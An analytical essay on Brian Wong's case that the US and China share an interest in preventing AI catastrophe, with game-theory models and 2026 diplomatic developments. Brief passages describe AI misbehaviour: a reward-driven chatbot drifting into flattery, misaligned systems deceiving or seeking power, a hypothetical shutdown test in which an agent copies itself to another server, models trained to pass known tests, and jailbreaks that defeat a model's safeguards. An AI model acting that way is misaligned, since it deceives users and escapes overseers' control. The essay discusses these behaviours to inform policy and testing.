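# Brian Wong's case for US–China cooperation on catastrophic AI risk

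## Who is Brian Wong, and why does Wong say both countries stand to lose from an AI catastrophe?

Brian Wong is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong who argues that preventing an AI catastrophe is in the self-interest of both the United States and China, and that they can act on this shared interest while remaining rivals. He reasons that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, whichever country built it. Wong makes this case most directly in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026).

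### Wong's background and writings on AI

Wong is an assistant professor trained in politics and philosophy, not computer science. HKU's *Full-time Teaching Staff* page lists three Oxford degrees and research on authoritarianism, colonialism and the ethics of geopolitics. Wong also writes for newspapers and magazines and, according to the INSEAD business school profile *Brian Wong*, briefs multinational companies, hedge funds and other investors on political risk. AI is a small part of this work. Of the ten essays from January to early June 2026 on the China-US Focus author page *Brian Wong*, one is about AI, and the others cover subjects such as Myanmar's elections and India's turn chairing BRICS.

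The main writings on AI, in order, are these:

- *If the U.S. and China Can’t Work Together on AI Regulation* (2023), for China-US Focus, an online magazine on relations between the two countries. Wong complains that neither country's AI rules deal with harm beyond its own borders.
- *Hong Kong Can Serve as a Critical Site for Sino-American AI Engagement* (2024), in which Wong separates subjects the two governments could usefully discuss from those, such as semiconductors and military strategy, where agreement is out of reach.
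- *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (2025), an attack on the idea of a two-country AI race.
- *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), a January essay for Fortune with Boris Babic, a Hong Kong colleague who works on data science, philosophy and law.
- *Hong Kong’s Cutting Edge in the World of AI Power* (2026) and, with the former university president Tony Chan, *Hong Kong is the hub for China’s AI IPOs* (2026). Both are spring essays that promote the city as a place for talks on governing AI.
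- The June 2026 essay on human extinction.

Babic and Wong also have a 2026 book, *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, in Cambridge University Press's Elements series. Accounts of the publication month differ. The hosts of Policy Prompt's 2026 podcast episode *The Middle Powers’ Stag Hunt* introduced the book as recently published, while Wong still called it "upcoming" in June.

The June essay opens with a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill on April 29, 2026. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) gives its title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal spoke, and two Chinese academics joined by video: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According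 to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng warned that nobody yet has the evidence or the practical means to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from causing catastrophe. Xue argued that countries share an interest in safety because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

The event drew criticism in Washington. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Two weeks later, however, President Trump returned from Beijing and said he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had discussed possible AI guardrails. Wong saw this as an opportunity.

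### The chatbot that learns to flatter

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people want or what is in their interest, and a system that fails to do this is misaligned. Wong explains the difficulty with an imaginary chatbot whose only objective is to make users feel happier after talking to it. A device detects signs of happiness in the user, and each good reading acts as a reward, which makes the chatbot more likely to produce the same kind of reply again. Nobody told the chatbot to flatter users, but flattery raises the reading, and so does showing them only opinions they like, so it drifts towards both.

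The chatbot is doing what its training rewarded, but a reading on a device is not the same as the user's good. Exactly what has gone wrong is harder to say than it looks. The chatbot may promote the wrong kind of happiness, or happiness built on falsehoods may not last. The answer depends on whether an AI system should serve people's preferences, desires or interests, which Wong leaves open. His argument doesn't depend on settling this, because any sensible account of alignment will count a system that threatens human survival as misaligned.

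Wong uses "existential risk" for that extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large-scale harm whether or not humanity could recover. The distinction is useful because several of Wong's scenarios are wars or cyberattacks that could be terrible without ending the species.

### The shared-interest argument

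Wong never lays the argument out step by step, but across the essays it comes to something like this:

1. A badly misaligned AI system could threaten the human species.
2. Harm of that kind doesn't stop at borders, so it would reach both the United States and China whichever country's system caused it.
3. Each government wants to protect itself and its own people from disaster.
4. So each government has a selfish reason to prevent such a system from doing harm, even if the other country built it.

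Wong mostly asserts that AI could threaten human survival. Wong writes that agents capable of this "can and will happen" if alignment fails, and presents this as something nearly everyone agrees on. The example of the flattering chatbot shows how a system can learn something its makers never wanted, but such a chatbot has little power over anyone except its user, and Wong doesn't explain how a badly chosen objective would lead to human extinction. Instead, Wong lists places where people are putting advanced AI to work, including autonomous weapons, plans for paralysing a country's transport and assistants for the mass market.

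Wong relies on Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk. Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. This figure is an expert's personal judgement, not a measurement. Hinton repeated his general warning at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, saying that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival, according to Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025). When Sanders put the 10–20% figure to the panel in April 2026, Zeng agreed that the danger was real but did not endorse the number.

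Wong's "will happen" can be consistent with Hinton's odds of one or two in ten, because Wong's phrase applies only if alignment fails, while Hinton's figure also covers futures where alignment succeeds.

The argument holds even if the risk is much lower than Hinton estimates. The United States and China have roughly 1.75 billion people between them. At a risk of one in a thousand, a hundredth of Hinton's lower figure, the expected loss in those two countries alone would still be about 1.75 million lives. A government that thinks Hinton is far too pessimistic would therefore have a selfish reason to act, unless it puts the risk at practically zero.

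The claim about borders is nearly true by definition for human extinction, which would leave no survivors in any country. It needs more support for smaller disasters. An AI failure that blacked out one country's power grid might leave its rival unharmed, or even at an advantage. In his 2023 essay, Wong says little about this beyond observing that the people at risk are not only "American citizens" or "Chinese citizens".

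Babic gave a better argument on Policy Prompt, using the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its own once a user grants it wide permissions. Such an agent can do unexpected damage in several countries at once. Babic said that laws requiring transparency and consent don't help much, because anyone can inspect the software and the user has consented to everything. Wong reached a similar conclusion by asking who should take responsibility when AI does harm. Blame tends to fall on the people closest to the accident, such as a junior engineer or an official who signed a form, while those with real power over the system escape it. Wong proposed, among other things, structural reform to hold those people accountable, and added that no government can manage AI alone.

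This supports the view that countries need each other's help with AI, but it doesn't quite show that every AI disaster would hurt both countries.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, challenges the step from shared danger to a selfish reason for preventing it. It argues that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner of the race gains supremacy, so the rational course for each state is to ignore the risk and race. That works only if a state's own racing makes no difference to the danger. Because two countries account for much of the race, each one's choices surely make some difference, and a leader who speeds up adds to the risk to their own population. The objection could still hold, because leaders may regard certain defeat as worse than a high chance of catastrophe. Wong's 2025 essay offers a partial answer, that unbridled development could produce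 "a world where everyone loses", but Wong doesn't weigh that outcome against the fear of losing to a rival.

A second difficulty is that the shared-interest argument treats the US and China as single actors. Wong himself objected to this on the podcast, because each country contains lobbies, companies and ministries that want different things. The objection hardly matters for extinction, because no faction would survive it. But if the risk is a lesser catastrophe, a company or a military service might gain from a gamble that is bad for the country as a whole, and a national interest in caution would not be enough to stop it.

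Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a similar argument in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He also starts from the extreme risks of AI and objects to talk of a zero-sum race. Babic and Wong use the stag hunt to examine whether rivals can act on a shared interest. In this game, everyone does best if all the players cooperate, but acting alone is safer if the others might not.

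### Three routes to disaster

The essays describe three broad ways AI could go badly wrong, and the two countries' shared interest differs slightly in each.

One route to catastrophe is losing control of a misaligned system. In 2025 Wong mentioned people losing control of autonomous or nuclear weapons, and misaligned AI that deceives and manipulates. The June 2026 essay lists dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans as behaviours to watch for. This route best fits the argument that both countries stand to lose, because the system itself is the threat and a government has reason to fear its own models as well as the other side's.

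Another possible catastrophe is a conflict between the United States and China in which both use AI. Wong cites former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who said that a war between them would be the first "AI war", and Wong adds that it could have only losers. The AI in such a war might work exactly as its makers intended. Both countries share an interest in avoiding the war, or at least in keeping it under human control. Wong argued in 2024 that neither side wants AI to replace human commanders in directing battlefield decisions. It is plausible that both would prefer this, but less obvious that either would hold back if it believed that faster, automated decisions would win.

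Third parties could also cause a catastrophe. Powerful AI is getting easier to acquire, and Wong worries that fanatical groups and rogue states might use a misaligned agent for extortion, partly because it is unpredictable. A government facing an ordinary threat can consider what the blackmailer wants and whether they would carry it out, but this blackmailer may not fully control the weapon, which may also be improving itself. Wong notes that winning this way could ruin the winner too. Neither Washington nor Beijing would obviously benefit from the blackmailer's success, so they may find it easiest to see a common enemy here. The exception would be a blackmailing state that is friendly with one of them, which Wong doesn't discuss.

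### How AI risk and geopolitical risk multiply each other

Wong's more distinctive claim is that the danger from AI and the danger from great-power rivalry make each other worse. In 2023 Wong wrote that mistrust between the two countries adds to the risks of AI. HDFF's *Book Talk by Dr. Brian Wong, Faculty of Political Science, Chulalongkorn University*, an account of a Bangkok event on Wong's later book, uses the term "risk multiplier". AI makes manipulation easier, speeds up escalation and gives small groups abilities that only states used to have, all of which can sharpen a conflict. Conflict in turn makes common safety standards harder to negotiate.

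If that's right, better relations between Washington and Beijing would reduce the risk from AI even without progress on alignment, and worse relations would raise it even if the technology stopped advancing. Wong attaches no numbers to "multiplier", so it is a metaphor, and the case depends on whether the examples are believable. Wong gave three in 2023.

Wong's most unusual argument concerns training data. China restricts access to much of its data, and leading American AI companies exclude users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Wong suggests that systems trained on such different material could develop hostile judgements and preferences towards the other country. An official who consulted such a system in a crisis might then get an inflated picture of the threat, and Wong later listed exaggerated risk among the likely outputs of models biased against the other side. It is easy to believe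 that a model picks up the slant of its training text, but developing hostile preferences of its own is a bigger step, and Wong offers no example of it.

The separation has also become less complete since 2023. Babic and Wong themselves point out that anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wong noted in April 2026 that Google's Gemini chatbot was available in Hong Kong, although OpenAI's products still were not. People in both countries can therefore compare answers from the two sides' systems, at least to some extent, even if the training data still differ greatly.

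The other two examples are more familiar. One is that dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, may end up in military or paramilitary operations. Rivalry makes that more likely, and it also gives each government a reason to suspect the other's civilian research. The other is that skilled hackers, whom Wong calls cyber-mercenaries, might break into AI-dependent systems to stoke a conflict. Wong doesn't explain how this would happen, but the danger is presumably that a government would see one of its systems malfunction, wrongly blame its rival and retaliate. In 2026, Babic and Wong give a similar warning that a breakdown in communication could start an escalatory spiral, with each side overestimating the threat from the other.

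## Why does Wong think rivalry need not prevent cooperation?

Two countries can both want to avoid an AI catastrophe and still race towards one, because each fears what happens if only the other races. Babic and Wong try to address this problem in their Fortune essay. They argue that the United States and China are in a situation closer to a stag hunt, where even selfish rivals can cooperate, and that "race" is the wrong word for it.

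### What counts as a race

The essay starts with the dispute over President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25% fee. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong think that arguing in these terms means assuming one country must win and the other must lose.

They define a race as a contest for a prize that is rivalrous, meaning that the two sides can't both enjoy it, and non-excludable, meaning that neither side can easily keep the other away from it. Fish in the open sea are a textbook case. No boat can easily keep others away from them, and a fish caught by one boat is gone for the others, so each boat has a reason to get there first.

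Their illustration is the car duel in the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*. Two teenagers drive towards a cliff. The first to swerve loses, but if neither swerves they both die. If one swerves and the other keeps going, neither has a reason to change, because the loser would die by driving straight on and the winner would lose his win by swerving. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because each would rather keep going if he knew the other would swerve.

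Game theorists call this "chicken." It's an odd example of a race as Babic and Wong define it, since the drivers aren't trying to reach anything, but it shows a contest in which cooperation is unstable.

Babic explained the idea more clearly on Policy Prompt. In the space race, everyone could tell when it was over and what the winner would get. AI has no such finish line, and the mathematics behind it is public, so there are few secrets to guard as countries guard nuclear ones. Babic gave an example of race thinking gone wrong: NeurIPS, the largest computer science conference, had just said it would refuse papers from institutions on a US restricted list, many of them Chinese. Babic couldn't see how turning away leading research helped the United States.

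That's persuasive for ordinary AI research but less so for superintelligence. If the first country to build it could overpower all the others, the race would have a finish line and a clear prize.

### From shared technology to the stag hunt

Babic and Wong say that AI models have the opposite properties from the prize in a race. The models are excludable, because OpenAI could shut out Chinese users, and they aren't strictly rivalrous, because one person running a DeepSeek model doesn't stop anyone else from running it. Babic and Wong concede that each extra user takes some energy, but that wasn't why OpenAI kept Chinese users out.

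They say that some economists call a situation with excludable, non-rivalrous resources a stag hunt, after a parable in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone hunts rabbits. The stag is better for all of them, but a hunter who waits for it while the others chase rabbits gets nothing. Babic thinks the two countries are stuck in the rabbit equilibrium, and that moving to the stag equilibrium is a political problem that mathematics can't solve.

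In the Fortune essay, the "stag", or reward for cooperating, is partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as a spiral of exaggerated fears or a reckless use of AI in a conflict. It also includes the commercial gains from developing AI in ways that benefit both countries. Wong's June essay is about human survival, which is a much bigger reward.

The essay is wrong to infer the type of game from the type of good. Economists usually call excludable, non-rivalrous goods club goods. A streaming service is one, since it can lock out people who don't pay, but one subscriber watching a film doesn't use it up. A game is a stag hunt because of how the players rank the possible outcomes, and club goods can appear in many kinds of games. Rousseau's original stag hunt is a counterexample to the essay's inference. Two hunters can't eat the same piece of venison, and nobody can fence off a wild forest, so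 the stag is rivalrous and non-excludable, which would make the hunt a race by the essay's definition.

It also matters what the countries are competing for. A government that cares mainly about military superiority wants something rivalrous, because only one country can be ahead, even if both can freely use the same models.

So Babic and Wong need a separate argument about payoffs. They can still use the point about sharing in it, because a country loses less by coming second if it also gets to use the technology.

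### A worked example

This example uses invented payoffs that are not Wong's. Each country either restrains its most dangerous AI development or races ahead with it. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one restrains, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

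Now suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 10. Each country's expected payoff then falls by 10*q* in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| Payoff to one country | Both restrain | Races alone | Restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe risk | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Catastrophe risk *q* | 4 | 5 − 10*q* | −10*q* | 2 − 10*q* |
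| *q* = 0.2 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

If China races, the United States should still race, because the danger is there anyway and racing at least keeps it from falling behind. But if China restrains, restraint now yields 4 and racing yields 5 − 10*q*, so restraint is better once *q* is above 0.1. Above that level the game is a stag hunt, even though neither country cares more about the other than before, because the one extra point from racing alone no longer makes up for the added danger.

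The 10% threshold comes from the invented numbers. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, a risk above 1% would be enough.

Even then, the countries may not cooperate. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* − 10*q*(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2 − 10*q*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 2/(1 + 10*q*). The United States would have to be more than two-thirds sure of China's restraint if *q* = 0.2, but only more than one-third sure if *q* = 0.5.

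Fear of defeat raises the trust needed for cooperation. Suppose that restraining alone is worth −5 instead of 0, before counting the catastrophe risk, because the rival would then dominate. The game still becomes a stag hunt at *q* = 0.1, since that depends only on what a country prefers to do when the other restrains. But at *q* = 0.2, the United States would have to be more than seven-eighths sure that China would restrain. Leaders who fear losing could therefore agree with Wong about the danger and still choose to race.

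The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. But a lone developer might have time to be careful, while a close race could tempt both sides to cut corners. If the risk is 5% with one racer and 30% with two, racing alone is worth 4.5, more than the 4 from mutual restraint. Joining a race that the other side has already started is worth −1, less than the −0.5 from staying out. The game is then chicken again, and each country would want to convince the other that it will never back down, which is dangerous between nuclear powers. To rule this out, Babic and Wong would have to show that even a country racing alone runs a serious risk.

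### What published models find

Many others reject the race framing. Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, collect essays against treating AI as a zero-sum contest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish country, but admits that this can sound like denying an obvious race. The formal models are more useful for testing Babic and Wong's argument because they specify the conditions required for stable cooperation.

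*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the think tank RAND, is the closest match to the worked example. It models two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that succeeds first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability *x* of succeeding first, where *x* is below one half. Any acceleration reduces both countries’ payoffs by *c*, which represents the shared risk.

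A country that speeds up against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the advantage of winning. If this gain is greater than *c*, the harm from the shared risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is like a stag hunt, with one Nash equilibrium in which both countries go slowly and another in which both accelerate. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so going slowly is stable only if *c* is greater than 2.

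Sharing the technology with the runner-up, as Babic and Wong discuss, raises *B*. If *B* rises from 2 to 6, a side gains only 1 by speeding up, so a smaller shared risk is enough to make cooperation stable.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version of the game with many rounds. Cooperation is easier if the decisive breakthrough is unlikely in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Wong's case would therefore be weaker if governments came to believe that superintelligence was very close, because they would expect to gain less from patience.

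Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds to the model the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

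*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple rule for how large the risk has to be. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. The threshold is 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that a leader might value winning enormously, since superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

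Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumption behind the usual case for racing is also a reason not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that's true, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, and a system that escaped its makers' control could overpower its makers too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and that two informed governments would both prefer not to build superintelligence.

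Their own example shows how fragile restraint is. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build. They would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for more possibilities. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad losing control must be, compared with how good a safe victory would be, before pausing makes sense. For two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

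- Below about 1.6 times as bad, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9 times, each country pauses even if the other races.

Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, which is another reason to think that sharing the benefits helps. A different problem can arise when one country is well ahead, because the leader may pause out of caution while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

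Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but anyone can check the algebra. Determining which numbers describe Washington and Beijing is harder.

### What the two governments believe

Cooperation depends on how leaders perceive the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues think concern about AI risks is growing, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But much of this evidence comes from the public and researchers, and the American government has changed since 2023, so the evidence may not show what leaders think now.

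In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration. They quote Trump's line that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

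One complacent government is enough to prevent cooperation. In the worked example, suppose that China puts *q* at 0.2 but the United States puts it at 0.05. The United States will race whatever China does, because 4.5 is more than 4. China knows this, so it does better by racing too. Persuading China that AI is dangerous would not lead to cooperation unless the United States also came to believe it.

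### Who is racing, and where to?

Wong also doubts that the two countries have the same goal for AI. According to HDFF, Wong said at the Bangkok book talk that some countries want AI mainly to improve factories and supply chains, while others want to automate office work. Rendall and colleagues give this some support, saying that China doesn't obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

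Different goals make cooperation easier only if one country can reach its goal without threatening the other. Even if China cared only about factories, it would still have reason to fear an American system that could defeat its army. Not everyone in China has the same goal, either. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

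This fits Wong's view that neither country is a single actor. In the Bangkok talk, Wong noted that even authoritarian governments have regulators fighting over jurisdiction and rivalries within the bureaucracy. Roussel and colleagues observe that in the United States, a ruling party that faces a presidential election every four years may prefer a quick win to the country's long-term interest.

On the podcast, Wong called AI a "multiplayer game". Wong uses this point against the race framing, but it is just as much a problem for a stag hunt with two hunters, and extra players can make cooperation harder. Suppose Chinese restraint depends on five companies, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all five do so is only 59%, below the two-thirds that the United States needs in the worked example at *q* = 0.2. A government that wants its rival's trust therefore has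 to show that it can restrain its own companies.

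## What does Wong propose, and how much of it exists?

Most of Wong's proposals are meant to help the United States and China learn enough about each other's AI to trust each other to show restraint. Wong published lists of proposals in September 2023 and June 2026, and called both low-hanging fruit. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold official talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Shared tests for dangerous behaviour, the first item on the 2026 list, were still a subject for future talks.

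### The 2023 list

Wong first proposed a joint AI safety committee of politicians, civil servants, academics and people from the main AI companies. It would meet often, online and in person, with the in-person meetings on neutral ground. Wong gave it three tasks:

- sharing findings about how AI systems behave and work, where possible
- finding rules for AI that both countries could accept
- limiting the data and methods that each country's developers use in training, so that their systems don't become hostile to the other country and its citizens

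The limits on training would be the hardest to agree on, because companies guard their training data and Beijing would have to let Americans comment on material that Chinese censors have shaped. It would be easier to compare how the two sides' finished models answer the same questions about a hypothetical crisis.

Wong also wanted some AI research to stay open to funding from the other country. To make this acceptable to security officials, Wong separated "technical research", such as the design of chips and advanced AI, from "management research" on how to govern AI. Universities would write clear and fairly lenient rules for joint projects on AI law, safety and policy. Wong was concerned about the chilling effect on academics of official suspicion, such as that created by the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage.

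That distinction works well for a comparison of American and Chinese AI laws but less well for safety research. Finding out whether a model deceives its testers is a safety question, but it requires an advanced model and people who understand how it works, so it would fall into both of Wong's categories.

Wong asked, at a minimum, for a full renewal of the 1979 US–China science and technology agreement, which the governments were then extending six months at a time. They let it lapse in August 2024 and signed a five-year extension that December. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. Washington includes AI in that category, so the agreement does little to help joint work on it.

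The last item on Wong's 2023 list was cooperation with other large economies on shared problems, using AI to plan for climate disasters and raise crop yields. This wouldn't do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, except perhaps by getting officials used to working together.

### The 2026 list

In his June 2026 essay, Wong replaces the broad committee with a track 1.5 committee, which mixes government officials with non-official experts. Its main job would be to keep a current list of danger signs and benchmarks, which are standard tests with comparable results. The tests would cover hazardous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans.

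Wong doesn't describe a test, but testers could, for example, tell an AI agent that they will shut it down at midnight, give it access to a second server, and count how often it copies itself there. If laboratories in both countries ran the test in the same way, they could compare how often their agents copied themselves. The list would need regular updates because a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it any safer in other situations.

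The committee would also give scientists and governance experts safe channels to compare "red flags" in particular models, so that they could find dangerous behaviour early rather than during a conflict. Wong is most concerned about closed models, which outsiders can't download and examine.

Wong's plan doesn't say what should happen when a model fails, such as whether its developer would have to stop work. It's also unclear what would make the channel safe. An engineer who told a foreign committee about a flaw in an unreleased model could lose their job or face prosecution, so both countries would probably need to change their laws to protect people who report.

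Wong next proposes that the two governments track and neutralise dangerous AI agents made by malicious third parties, such as fanatical groups. Wong accepts that governments can't stop people from getting hold of powerful AI, but denies that this makes prevention hopeless. Wong calls for "comprehensive preventative and responsive strategies" but doesn't say what these would include. Presumably the governments would exchange the names of suspects, samples of malicious software or signs of an attack under way. Names would be the hardest to share, because they reveal whom a country's spies are watching.

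The two sides may also disagree about who the third parties are. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His proposed response was for American laboratories to keep their lead. An official who thinks this way may see Chinese software as part of the threat and be reluctant to work with China to track it.

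Finally, Wong wants universities on both sides to work together more openly on understanding existential risk and explaining it to the public.

The 2026 list is narrower than the one from 2023 and more concerned with extreme danger. It drops crop yields, climate planning and limits on training data, and adds a proposal on malicious groups, which Wong mentioned in 2023 only as a source of harm. The biggest change is that Wong now wants the committee to measure what the models can do, rather than look for common rules as in 2023. Measuring first seems sensible, since it's hard to write a rule against hazardous autonomy before agreeing on how to recognise it. But it also moves the committee's work from governance towards the technical research that Wong had earlier treated as too sensitive to share.

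### Sharing methods or sharing findings

To argue for joint tracking, Wong quotes Christina Knight and Scott Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They point out that one person could use AI to attack power grids or hospital networks from "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". They also cite US government research on R1-0528, a 2025 model from China's DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard tricks for getting round a model's safety controls produced harmful answers 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. Newer models may do better or worse, but weak safeguards on a downloadable model are a problem for every country.

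Knight and Singer share Wong's diagnosis but instead recommend that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers while keeping quiet about the specifics of what they find. For example, the two sides could compare how they set up experiments for red teams, the groups that attack a model to expose its weaknesses, including the use of other language models as attackers. Each side would keep its most effective attacks secret.

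Knight and Singer apply the same rule to laboratory studies of biological risk. In these studies, researchers with different levels of expertise would try to make a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance, some with an AI system's help and some with only the published literature. The countries could share the safety procedures and the choice of stand-in, but not the methods experts use to get the model to help. On safeguards, they would allow talks about content filters and limits on use, which developers add around a model, but rule out anything that requires access to the model's inner workings.

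Wong's channel for red flags would go further, because it would carry the findings themselves. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers a weakness that makes most advanced models, including American ones, willing to help design a pathogen. Under Knight and Singer's rule, the laboratory could explain how it ran the experiment, and the Americans might find the weakness months later or not at all. Under Wong's proposal, it could warn them about the weakness. That is more useful in an emergency, but it needs much more trust because a rival could use the warning to attack the models. Starting with methods and moving to findings later would be a reasonable compromise.

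Knight and Singer give some support to Wong's track 1.5 format. They say the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who were more interested in foreign policy and chip controls. They propose bringing in researchers who understand the technology and are close to government but not part of it, for example from Tsinghua University or the Shanghai AI Lab.

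### Other countries and Hong Kong

Wong sees AI as a game with many players, which leaves a role for middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each superpower, which would keep some contact going when relations between the two are poor.

Wong would prefer to hold meetings in Hong Kong, but the city is part of China, so it doesn't fit well with Wong's 2023 call for neutral ground. Visiting academics may not mind, but American officials could well object. Some members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, are on good terms with both powers, and a member such as Singapore would more easily count as neutral.

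China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington. A UN forum would give a voice to countries that would suffer from a catastrophe they had no part in causing. But agreement on a test of hazardous autonomy matters most among the few countries able to build systems with such autonomy.

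### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, six months after Geneva, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify that either side was complying. The next notable step came after the Beijing summit of May 2026, when President Trump mentioned possible guardrails.

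Progress was faster in September. During trade talks in New York, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led what CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* calls a first dialogue on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, after which both governments announced an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

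*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026". The White House also writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the Super Intelligence Dialogue isn't only about systems far more capable than people.

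The same summit produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if the danger is a war in which both sides use AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If he is right, they went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two parts of his description differ in scope. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule, but might not break the second, which covers only major actions.

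The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and keep it always under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report doesn't mention a military agreement. Bessent's version fits Wong's view that neither side wants AI to replace human commanders, but without a joint text, it is only one government's description of a conversation.

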